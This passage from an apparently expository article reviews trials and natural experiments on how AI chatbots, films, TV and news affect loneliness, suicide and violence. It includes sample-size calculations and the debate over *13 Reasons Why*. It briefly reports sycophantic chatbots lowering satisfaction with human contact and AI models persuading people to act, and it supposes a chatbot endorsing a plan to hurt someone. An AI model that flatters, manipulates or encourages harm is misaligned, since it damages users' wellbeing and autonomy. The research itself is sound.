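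The division assumes that the offer affects mood only by changing use, which is debatable because an extra $125 may itself cheer people up.

Participants also knew which group they were in, and someone who has agreed to quit for six weeks may expect to feel better. Because the control group also quit, for one week, everyone was in a study about quitting, which reduced this problem but could not remove it. A trial that compares two versions of a chatbot can avoid the problem by not telling participants which version they have.

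Another complication is that effects can spread. If Maria gives up her chatbot and phones Sam in the control group instead, both may feel less lonely, and the measured difference shrinks. The effect could also be larger if a whole school stopped at once, because everyone would have more people to talk to. Researchers can assign entire schools to deal with this, but pupils at the same school resemble each other, so each one adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

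*1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

where m is the number of participants per school and ρ is the correlation between pupils at the same school. With 101 participants per school and a correlation of only 0.01, the trial needs twice as many people.

### Giving up Facebook, and giving up ChatGPT

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) established the design in an earlier experiment. It randomised 2,897 Facebook users, and one group deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. That group spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, knew less about the news, and reported greater well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

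The later study found less evidence that people switched to offline activities. It tracked some participants' phones and found that about three quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The study therefore largely compared using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same design for chatbots. The study randomised 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group of 306 gave up AI assistants for 14 days, and a control group of 319 gave them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

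Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.028), and two weeks after the ban ended the gap was 0.16. That group also met more people face to face. There was no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some reported asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. If that explains the result, a chatbot can make people lonelier even when they don't use it for companionship.

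The result needs replication. The team had designed the study to detect effects of 0.3, three times as large as the one it found. Dropout was also higher in the control group than in the two-week group, perhaps because of the payments. In the control group, whose bonus was $5.71, 74% completed the final survey of the intervention, compared with 86% of the two-week group, who stood to earn an $80 bonus. If the control participants who dropped out were those with the busiest social lives, the remaining ones would look lonelier than the original group. Reweighting the data to account for dropouts gave similar estimates, but it can correct only for characteristics the researchers recorded.

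Withdrawal trials estimate what happens when existing users stop, which is what a parent or regulator considering a ban needs to know. They don't show how starting affected those people. A user who let friendships lapse over two years may not rebuild them in two weeks, so the trial could understate the original harm. Someone who misses the chatbot may feel worse for a few days, which could make the product look more beneficial than it is. Zhao and colleagues found larger reductions in loneliness among people who had held accounts for longer. This fits an effect that builds up over time, but the study did not randomise how long people had held accounts.

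The participants are also unusual. Fewer than 1% of the users whom Facebook and Instagram invited took part in Allcott and colleagues' 2025 study, and only people willing to quit for $25 a week could join. People deeply attached to a chatbot would probably refuse such an offer, and recruiting current users would miss those who had already stopped because it harmed them.

### Assigning a kind of chatbot

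OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab instead randomised how people used the chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

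The differences between the assigned groups were small. After adjustment for time spent, people assigned either voice were slightly less lonely than those assigned text (coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03) and less dependent on the chatbot. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06).

People who spent more time with the chatbot were also lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The study did not randomise how long people talked, so this is a correlation, and lonely people may talk for longer. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper from OpenAI, lists preregistered questions about voice and topic but none about time.

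Even the comparisons between assigned groups have weaknesses. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 finished. The team also excluded people who missed three daily tasks in a row or used the wrong mode, so this was not an intention-to-treat analysis. Adjusting for time spent adds further bias, because the assigned mode affected how long people talked. They talked for 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares typical users of the expressive voice with text users who are keener than most, which brings back the self-selection that randomisation had removed.

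Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the fall. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoided this problem by assigning some people to use the chatbot Replika and others to play games.

A British trial kept far more of its participants. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. They added a signal to the model's internal activity rather than relying on written instructions, which users can persuade a chatbot to ignore. Of the 1,996 adults who began four weeks of weekday conversations with one of five versions, 91% reached the end, and dropout did not differ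 significantly between versions.

The relationship-seeking versions increased sadness at the end of each week's conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the versions that avoided relationships. They had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals exclude an average effect of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation over a month, but they don't exclude serious harm to a few people.

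The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either their emotions or British politics. Those who discussed emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06). It is unclear whether the emotional conversations harmed emotional health or the political ones improved it. The researchers compared both groups with people from a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, but participants were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

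*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies. In the longest, people who spent three weeks with a chatbot that readily affirmed their views became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. This does not contradict the British result, because satisfaction can fall before people see less of their friends.

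### Companions and therapists

Whether a companion chatbot relieves loneliness depends heavily on what it is compared with. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a trial led by Ruo-Ning Li of the University of British Columbia. Nearly 300 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI companion, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a fellow student became measurably less lonely.

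The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. It also cites experiments with the opposite result, in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling did and about as much as talking to a stranger.

A trial of a therapy chatbot shows why a comparison group matters. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people with depression who used the university's chatbot, Therabot, but that figure measures change over time in one group. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025) describes the full trial, which put about half of its 210 adult participants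 on a waiting list. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 7.9 points with Therabot and 4.2 points on the waiting list, so roughly half of the improvement would probably have happened without the chatbot.

The remaining difference is large, but comparison with a waiting list tends to make a treatment look more effective than it is, because people on the list know they are getting nothing and may put off looking for other help. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used a better design in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They randomised 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone, which can separate the benefit of the therapeutic method from that of talking to any chatbot.

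Other results are mixed. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of the Flourish app, reports benefits for students' well-being. It also reports that 58% of participants described improvements when asked what using the app was like, but that percentage has no comparison group. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten trials and found a moderate reduction in depression (d = −0.40), but essentially no reduction in anxiety in eight trials that measured it (d = −0.03).

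*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a generative AI chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) also reports no benefit. A result about access measures the effect of offering the chatbot. If few of the women used it, it could still have helped those who did, but a health service that offered it in the same way should expect little benefit.

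### From changed opinions to changed behaviour

All of these trials rely mainly on self-reports. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured what people did. In two preregistered experiments, 14,779 British adults talked for about seven minutes with an AI model that either urged them to sign a real petition or discussed a neutral topic. To count as having signed, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

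Persuasion raised the share of people who signed petitions by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also increased donations to the organisations behind the petitions.

The team then ran the trial-level test of a proxy, checking whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most. They found no sign of this. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while behaviour changed mostly among those who already did.

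With only 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.5, so opinions may still be a moderately good proxy. But the result calls for caution in research on violence, because a chatbot that left average opinions about violence unchanged could still lead a few existing sympathisers to act, and a questionnaire about opinions would not detect this.

Signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, so we can infer little about assault or suicide from the size of the effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested a somewhat more demanding act, giving real money to charity, and found that an AI model was better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to do it. Researchers cannot ethically go much further, for example by randomising people to be talked into violence.

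### How many people a suicide trial needs

To measure suicide itself, a trial has to be enormous. If p₀ is the risk without the exposure and p₁ the risk with it, the standard formula for comparing two proportions is

*people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²*

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. At 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, p₀ is 0.00014. If the exposure doubles the risk, p₁ is 0.00028, and the sum in square brackets is about 0.00042. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.00042 / 0.00014², or about 170,000 people in each group, followed for a year.

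| Risk ratio | People per group | Expected suicides without exposure | Expected suicides with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 170,000 | 24 | 47 |
| 1.5 | 560,000 | 78 | 118 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 million | 432 | 518 |

The required sample size grows quickly as the effect shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference in risk. Detecting a risk ratio of 1.1, which meant 140 additional deaths a year among ten million users in the earlier example, would take nearly 12 million people per group.

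Non-compliance makes the required sample even larger. If only one user in five stops using a chatbot when encouraged to, and the chatbot doubles those users' risk, the risk ratio between the assigned groups is about 1.2 instead of 2. The trial then needs 3.1 million people per group rather than 170,000.

Existing trials are far too small to measure an effect on suicide. The OpenAI and MIT study followed 981 people for four weeks, and the expected number of suicides in a group that size over that period is about 0.01.

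### Larger trials, commoner outcomes and pooled results

Only the companies that run chatbots can easily randomise millions of people. Their most useful trial would probably test a safeguard among users already in danger. If the suicide rate in that group were ten times the national average, a trial could detect a 20% reduction in suicides with about 250,000 people per group, compared with 2.5 million in the general population. OpenAI's estimates of how many of its users are in crisis suggest that it could find enough people for such a trial.

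The company would have to identify these users before assigning the safeguard. If it counted people as at risk only when they mentioned suicide during the trial, a safeguard that discouraged such mentions would change who was in the comparison. The company would also need death records, since a user who stops using the chatbot may only have switched to another one.

Trials of more common outcomes need even fewer people. Detecting a doubling of hospital-treated suicide attempts takes about 4,700 people per group. Universities could reach that number by pooling the results of ten year-long trials, each comparing a chatbot with no chatbot in 1,000 people. If each trial followed people for only four weeks, universities would need more than 120 trials.

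By pooling trials, regulators detected a risk from antidepressants that no single trial was likely to establish. Pooling works best if the teams agree beforehand on how to define and record a suicide attempt.

### Consent and stopping rules

Technology companies routinely test product changes on users who don't know they are in an experiment. In 2014, researchers revealed that Facebook had altered the emotional content of 689,003 people's news feeds to see whether this changed what they posted. The company pointed to its terms of service, but the journal that published the study later expressed concern that the users had not given informed consent.

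US research rules let an ethics board waive consent when a study carries minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver. That could cover a trial of a reminder to take a break. A waiver is much harder to defend for a trial that may affect whether people die, especially one that links their private conversations to hospital records. Users could instead agree in advance to receive one of several versions, without learning which. Those who agree may differ from those who don't, so the results may generalise less well to all users.

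Researchers also have to look after participants, which can change the result. Kirk and colleagues held weekly debriefings and provided a button to end a conversation and report harm, which participants used only for technical problems. The OpenAI and MIT team watched for extreme use and gave people mental health resources. If a participant reveals a plan for suicide, researchers who see it should get them help, whichever group they are in. A trial with these safeguards may therefore find less harm than the same chatbot causes when no one is monitoring its users. Excluding suicidal people would make the trial safer but leave out the people the question is mainly about.

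A large trial also needs an independent committee that sees the results as they arrive and can stop the trial. One such committee ended part of the trial of heart-rhythm drugs after deaths mounted among patients taking them. But each look at the data raises the chance of at least one false positive, which reaches about 14% after five evenly spaced looks at the usual 5% threshold. Many trials therefore stop early only if an interim p-value is below 0.001.

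For suicide, that threshold may be too strict. Halfway through the trial designed to detect a doubling of risk, the committee would expect about 12 deaths in one group and 24 in the other. That difference has a p-value of about 0.05, so under the rule the trial would continue, and if the harm is real, about 12 more people would die because of the exposure before it ended. A committee can require weaker evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, and accept that it will sometimes stop a trial of a harmless product. It has to choose the threshold before the first participant joins, because afterwards it will know which group the deaths are in.

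## Natural experiments: films, suicide stories and changes in access to AI

When a studio releases a violent film, a celebrity dies by suicide, or a regulator blocks a chatbot, millions of people's exposure can change without a researcher assigning it. Such a change is a natural experiment if it happens for reasons unrelated to people's underlying risk. It can cover enough assaults or suicides for researchers to measure an effect on those harms directly, but they have to show that nothing else explains the result.

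### Violent films and assaults

In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, Dahl and DellaVigna (2008) examined whether assaults in the United States rise on days when many people watch violent films. They used violence ratings from the website Kids-in-Mind, which scores films from 0 to 10, and classed films rated 8 or more, such as *Hannibal*, as strongly violent and those rated 5 to 7, such as *Spider-Man*, as mildly violent. Between 1995 and 2004, the weekend audience for strongly violent films ranged from almost nobody to 12 million, depending largely on what studios had just released. They matched these audiences to about 2.3 million assaults reported to police on 1,563 Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays.

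When Dahl and DellaVigna adjusted only for the year, days with larger audiences for violent films had more assaults. So did days with larger audiences for non-violent films, because people go to the cinema and fight more in summer and on holidays. Once they also adjusted for the season, the day of the week and holidays, days with larger audiences for violent films had fewer assaults.

Weather could still mislead them, since a rainy Saturday fills cinemas and empties the streets. They adjusted for it, and also used an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts the exposure but can affect the outcome only through the exposure. Their instrument was each film's predicted audience, which they calculated from its audience the following weekend. Films lose viewers at a fairly regular rate, so next weekend's figure gives a good estimate of this weekend's audience without any influence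 from this weekend's rain. In its simplest form, the method calculates

*effect of exposure = change in outcome per unit of instrument / change in exposure per unit of instrument*

Allcott and colleagues did the same division when some people ignored their offer to leave Facebook, but their instrument was random assignment. Without randomisation, researchers have to assume that nothing else links the instrument to the outcome, and a storm that lasted two weekends would violate this assumption.

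Assaults between 6 p.m. and midnight fell by 1.3% for every additional million viewers of strongly violent films and by 1.1% for every additional million viewers of mildly violent ones. Between midnight and 6 a.m., they fell by 1.9% and 2.1% respectively. Non-violent films had smaller effects that were not statistically significant, and violent films made little difference in the daytime, when few people were watching them.

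Dahl and DellaVigna also ran placebo tests, a kind of negative control. They paired each date with film audiences from another year in which that date fell on the same day of the week. If leftover seasonal patterns explained the result, these mismatched audiences should also have predicted assaults, but none of the nine estimates was significant. Audiences two or three weeks later showed no consistent relationship with assaults either, although two of those 18 estimates were significant.

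### What the audience would otherwise have done

The simplest explanation for the fall in the evening is that people sitting in a cinema cannot easily assault anyone, which Dahl and DellaVigna call voluntary incapacitation. A million viewers were about one in 300 Americans, so if they were typical and the outing took half the evening, assaults should have fallen by only 0.17%. To produce a fall of 1.3%, people who commit assaults would have to be 7.6 times as common in the audience as in the population. The age and sex of the audience could account for part of this. In spending diaries, households headed by someone under 30 were over-represented at strongly violent films by a factor of 2.2, and single young men by a factor of 2.9. The rest would have to come from differences within these groups, which the diaries could not measure.

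The fall in assaults after midnight needs another explanation, because the films were over by then. Almost no American cinemas served alcohol, so an evening at a film may have replaced an evening of drinking. The estimates were about 1.5 times as large for assaults that involved alcohol or drugs as for other assaults. In the diaries, people also appeared to drink less away from home when violent films drew large audiences, but that result was not statistically significant.

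None of this contradicts the laboratory experiments, because they use a different comparison. Suppose a group of young men would commit 10 assaults after a violent film, 8 after a comedy and 15 after a night in a bar. A laboratory experiment comparing the two films would find that the violent one adds two assaults. A study of film releases would find that it prevents five, if the men would otherwise have gone to the bar. The laboratory result would help a television station choose trailers to show during a family programme, and the field result would help a government predict the effect of banning violent films.

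Dahl and DellaVigna saw a hint of the laboratory effect in their own data. Strongly violent films attracted more young men than mildly violent ones, so they should have prevented more assaults after midnight. Instead they prevented slightly fewer (1.9% compared with 2.1%), though the difference is too small to be strong evidence.

Dahl and DellaVigna estimate that violent films prevented about 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. They assume that the rest of the country resembled the places in their police data, which overrepresented smaller cities. The estimate also covers only the short run. Assaults did not rebound over the next three weeks, but the study cannot show whether years of watching violent films make people more violent, and Dahl and DellaVigna warn against using it to answer that question.

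### Televised fighting and the longer run

Lindo, Swensen and Waddell (2022), in *Effects of Violent Media Content*, tried to measure effects over several years. They studied *The Ultimate Fighter*, a reality show about mixed martial arts that began on the American cable channel Spike TV in January 2005 and made the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) widely popular. Counties differed in how many people watched the first season, which suggests a method called difference-in-differences:

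*effect = (after − before where exposure rose more) − (after − before where exposure rose less)*

If violent crimes fall from 100 to 94 a month in a county with many viewers, and from 80 to 78 in a county with few, the show's estimated effect is a fall of four crimes a month. The counties may start at different levels, but the method assumes that crime would have changed by the same amount in both without the show (common trends).

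That assumption is doubtful if counties with many viewers of a channel aimed at men have different crime trends. Lindo and colleagues therefore combined the method with an instrument, the channel's November 2004 ratings in the Monday night slot that the show later took over. The slot then carried mostly other kinds of programme, such as a comedy made from Japanese game show footage, but its ratings could still predict who watched the show because people tend to keep their viewing habits. The team also adjusted for how much each county watched the channel overall, so in effect they compared counties that watched the same amount of Spike TV but at different times of the week.

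In data from 8,750 police agencies, an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the first-season rating reduced violent crime by 0.55% over the following four years (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 1.08%). The fall began in the month of the premiere, with no sign of it in the previous two years. After 2008 the estimate was no longer significant, possibly because most people who would enjoy the sport had found it anyway by then.

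The effect is implausibly large if it came only from the additional viewers. In an average county, the additional 0.1 percentage points of viewers is about 1,200 people and the 0.55% reduction is about 7.5 violent crimes a month, so each year the show would have prevented one crime for every 13 additional viewers. Lindo and colleagues reply that these viewers probably drew in friends and went on to watch many other fights. But a different statistical model gave a reduction of only 0.14%.

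They also examined 91 live UFC events and found about 0.5% fewer assaults in bars in the second hour. That was the only significant result among more than twenty hourly estimates for bars, which is about what you would expect by chance. Together, these results are decent evidence that the show did not cause a large rise in violence, and weak evidence that it reduced violence. They can't show what repeated exposure from early childhood would do.

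Other natural experiments have found that media increased violence. Lindo and colleagues cite research finding that Rwandan radio broadcasts calling for the extermination of the Tutsi increased participation in killings, Nazi radio incited antisemitic acts, and the film *The Birth of a Nation* led to lynchings and race riots. They also cite evidence that the spread of the internet affected sex crime. The radio broadcasts named a group to attack, unlike blockbusters or cage fights. A chatbot that endorses a user's plan to hurt a particular person may have more in common with the broadcasts, so we shouldn't assume that the reassuring results for films and televised fights apply to it.

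### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenage girl's suicide, on 31 March 2017. Because the whole country could watch it from the same day, researchers had no unexposed region to compare. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, instead used an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after an event with a continuation of the earlier pattern:

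*log of expected suicides = level + trend × month + seasonal pattern + step × (0 before release, 1 after) + change in trend × months since release*

A step of 0.25 means about 28% more suicides than the earlier pattern predicts. The method assumes that this pattern would have continued without the event.

Among Americans aged 10 to 17, the suicide rate in April 2017 was 29% higher than expected (95% confidence interval 9% to 53%). The team used a separate forecast to estimate that there were 195 additional suicides by the end of the year. The rate among adults did not change significantly. The team used homicides as a negative control because social conditions affect them too, but the series should not. The homicide rate among 10- to 17-year-olds barely changed (a ratio of 1.01).

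Two details complicate a causal interpretation. Bridge and colleagues had predicted a larger effect on girls, who share the main character's sex, but only the rise among boys was significant. The ratio for girls was 1.15, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.50, so the data do not establish that girls were unaffected or that the effect differed by sex. The rate was also above the forecast in March, when the series had been available for no more than a day.

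The psychologist Daniel Romer analysed the same data in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020). Suicide among males aged 15 to 19 had risen by 20% from 2016 to 2017, which Romer thought far too much to blame on one programme. After removing a curved long-term trend, he still found a rise among boys in April, but it was no larger than the rise in March, and he found no increase in the next three months. Netflix had made a similar objection, according to AFP's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019), pointing to increases among girls in November 2016 and March 2017, both before the release.

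Bridge and colleagues replied in *Romer study fails at following core principles of reanalysis* (2020) that Netflix had advertised the series to young people throughout March, that both their models had allowed for trends and seasons, and that Romer had ignored seasons. They also noted that a boy in the series attempts suicide, and that Romer had reproduced their April result and had not preregistered his analysis.

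Romer replied in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020) that Twitter discussion of the series rose sharply in April, and that searches related to suicide did not noticeably increase until 6 April. The trailers could explain the March increase in suicides only if they did as much harm as the series itself. He added that the estimate of 195 deaths relied on a forecast that assumed a straight trend, when the real trend was curving upwards, and that Bridge and colleagues did not appear to have preregistered their analysis either.

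Bridge and colleagues got similar results when they left March out or counted it as part of the period after the release, so the April estimate does not depend on how they classified March. This doesn't explain why March was already high, and Romer's evidence about online attention makes the trailers an unlikely explanation.

Other studies did not settle the matter. Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, found that suicides increased among young people but in no other age group. That fits contagion, but they too urged caution. Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, reviewed 27 studies of the series and concluded that none could establish causation. One study they reviewed reported 40 more suicides than expected among people under 30 in Ontario, but no increase in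 deaths by the method shown in the series. The review also describes a later analysis by Romer, which found no effect after adjusting for seasonal patterns, long-term trends and similarity between neighbouring periods.

In the weekly data used in that analysis, adolescent suicides follow the school year and usually rise from March to April. Bridge and colleagues were therefore right that seasons mattered, although in 2020 Romer had seen no seasonal cycle in the monthly data. But the result weakens their main conclusion, because a normal spring rise on top of a worsening trend could explain much of the increase they saw.

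The national figures neither justify blaming the series for 195 deaths nor rule out that it did harm. It may have pushed some viewers towards suicide and others towards seeking help, and a national total reflects only the net effect. If Netflix had published viewing figures by county, researchers could have checked whether suicides rose most where teenage viewing was highest.

### Celebrity suicides and stories of coping

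The evidence on news about celebrity suicides is much stronger. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* cites a meta-analysis in which suicides rose by 13% after such reports. When the reports described the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%. General reporting of suicide made almost no difference. Researchers call imitation following media coverage the Werther effect, after a Goethe novel whose hero kills himself.

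Celebrity deaths suit an interrupted time series because they happen suddenly, without advance publicity, and in different seasons, years and countries. A coincidence that could distort the result for one death is unlikely to recur across dozens. In *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, Ha and Yang (2021) found that suicides in South Korea rose by 16.4% within a day of reports about a celebrity's suicide. People responded more strongly when the celebrity was of their own sex, and some used the same method, which a general rise in unemployment or a change in the weather would not explain.

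The average may still be too high. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* warns that researchers often chose cases themselves and may have favoured deaths that seemed to have had an impact. Suicides in the United States were roughly 10% higher than expected in the five months after the actor Robin Williams died in 2014, but they did not rise significantly after the singer Kurt Cobain died. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* describes a study of 109 celebrity suicides in Japan that found an increase of only 4.7%. A study that included less famous people would be expected to find a smaller effect, though this one also covered a different country.

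The evidence is much less clear for fictional suicides, according to *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*. Viewers know that a character is invented, and a drama reaches its audience more gradually than breaking news.

Stories about people who cope with suicidal thoughts may prevent suicides. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is talked out of killing himself. In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song about a suicidal caller who gets help, and named it after the national suicide helpline's phone number. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Logic's hip hop song*, compared daily helpline calls and suicides during the periods when the song attracted the most attention with the usual pattern. GPB, a public broadcaster in Georgia, reported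 that calls rose and that there may have been 245 fewer suicides.

This evidence is promising but more limited than the evidence on celebrity deaths, since it comes from one song and a few dates. A helpline official also told GPB that calls had risen by 26% or 27% that year, largely because of the song. That is much weaker evidence, because many other things can raise calls over a whole year.

The findings on coping and on methods suggest that the content of a message about suicide matters more than the mention of suicide itself. The most informative natural experiments for chatbots may therefore be updates that change how a model answers people in distress.

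### The changes that AI offers

Companies and regulators have already changed access to AI many times for reasons unrelated to any individual user's health.

| Change | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | ChatGPT failed for many users for over ten hours in June 2025 | Too short for rare outcomes |
| National ban | Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in April 2023 | Users could get around the block |
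| Retired model | OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, soon restored it for paying users, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 | Losing a favourite model can itself cause distress |
| Age limit | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025 | Teenagers can lie about their age or switch apps |
| Staggered launch | Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to the public in Britain in July 2023 and in the European Union in May 2024 | People could already use ChatGPT |

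Some of the best-known studies of these changes measured productivity or use. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky applied difference-in-differences to the Italian ban, using data on more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. The result is useful for a study of harm mainly because it shows how quickly people regained access. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that less stock was traded during ChatGPT outages.

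*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, comes closer to showing harm. They studied how users reacted after the companion app Replika removed erotic role play in 2023. Many felt that their companion had become someone else, and mourned it. This is evidence that a sudden change can hurt attached users. The study doesn't show whether these users would have been better or worse off if they had never used the app, and it didn't measure suicide attempts or hospital visits.

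The Italian ban could not have revealed even a large effect on suicide. Italy has roughly 330 suicides a month. If 3% of Italians used ChatGPT at the time and it doubled their risk, a complete ban would have prevented about 10 deaths that month, but the monthly total typically varies by about 18 by chance.

A study of outages needs an outcome that is common and can be timed exactly, such as calls to a helpline. But a rise in calls is hard to interpret. In the study of Logic's song, it counted as good news. During an outage, the extra calls could come from people distressed at losing the chatbot, or from people now talking to a trained person instead of a machine.

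### A study that researchers could run now

Character.AI's age limit is more promising, because it lasted, affected a group that worries parents and regulators, and left slightly older users alone. Researchers could compare hospital-treated suicide attempts among Americans aged 13 to 17 with those among people aged 18 to 22. They would use December 2025 to May 2026 as the period after the change, and the same months a year earlier as the period before, so that the school year affects both equally:

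*effect = (change in log attempts at ages 13–17) − (change in log attempts at ages 18–22)*

To see whether this could work, suppose that each age group has 20 million people and 500 suicide attempts per 100,000 a year. Suppose that 5% of the younger group used the app and that it raised their risk of an attempt by half. Removing it would prevent about 1,250 attempts in six months, or 2.4% of the group's total. The chance error in the comparison would be about 0.9%, so the study would have nearly an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the study counted suicides instead, the chance error would be about twice the size of the effect. Hospital figures also vary more than chance alone implies, so the true chance of detection would be lower.

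The researchers would first have to check that use actually fell. If half of the teenagers moved to a similar app, the effect would halve and the study would need four times as many attempts to detect it. They could then run several checks:

- **False dates.** Repeat the analysis as if the limit had begun in November 2023 or 2024. A similar "effect" in those years would mean that the two age groups were already on different paths.
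- **An unrelated outcome.** Count cases of appendicitis, which the app cannot influence. A change would point to a problem with the hospital records.
- **Dose.** Check whether attempts changed most in areas where more teenagers had used the app, as Lindo and colleagues did with television ratings.
- **The announcement period.** Character.AI announced the limit in late October and cut teenagers' time before it took full effect. The researchers should decide in advance to leave those weeks out, which would avoid another argument like the one over March 2017.
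- **Other changes.** OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and a California law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Leaving out California would deal with the law. Nothing as simple would remove the effect of the parental controls, which also applied only to teenagers.

A fall in suicide attempts would be evidence that restricting teenagers' chatbot use helped, but because of the parental controls, it could not show how much of the fall was due to Character.AI's restrictions. A rise would suggest that some teenagers had lost support they relied on. National hospital data often take a year or more to reach researchers, so a team could still preregister its age groups, dates and diagnostic codes before seeing the figures for 2026.

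## Whether content replaces harmful behaviour or encourages it: pornography

Violent films seem to have prevented assaults by keeping their audience in the cinema for the evening. Pornography might prevent sexual violence more directly, by satisfying a desire that would otherwise lead to it. It might also strengthen that desire or make coercion seem normal. Researchers have argued about this since the 1970s, and the argument now extends to AI-generated images and chatbots that play sexual roles.

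### Three hypotheses and what they predict

Under the substitution hypothesis, a person with access to pornography commits fewer sexual offences than the same person would without it. Under the reinforcement hypothesis, that person commits more. Under the selection hypothesis, pornography has no effect on offending, but people already inclined to offend watch more of it.

| Hypothesis | Effect on a person's offending | Users compared with non-users | Offences after access expands |
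|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Lowers it | May still offend more | Fall |
| Reinforcement | Raises it | Usually offend more | Rise |
| Selection | None | Offend more | No change |

Users can offend more often than non-users under all three. In an invented population of 10,000 men, 1,000 are inclined to offend and 900 of these watch pornography, as do half of the other 9,000. Without pornography, 4% of the inclined men and 0.4% of the others would offend. Watching pornography cuts both risks by a quarter. Even so, 0.75% of users offend, compared with 0.48% of non-users, because most of the inclined men are users. A survey comparing the two groups would therefore make pornography look dangerous, even though it prevents offences in this population.

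The hypotheses can also be true together. *The Relationship between Pornography use and Harmful Sexual Attitudes and Behaviours*, a British literature review, describes findings that point to a circular relationship, in which hostile men seek out pornography and become more hostile. Under the confluence model, a leading theory of sexual aggression, pornography mainly raises the risk among men with other risk factors, such as hostility towards women. The average effect could then be close to zero even if the effect on a few men were serious.

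### Two meta-analyses with opposite headlines

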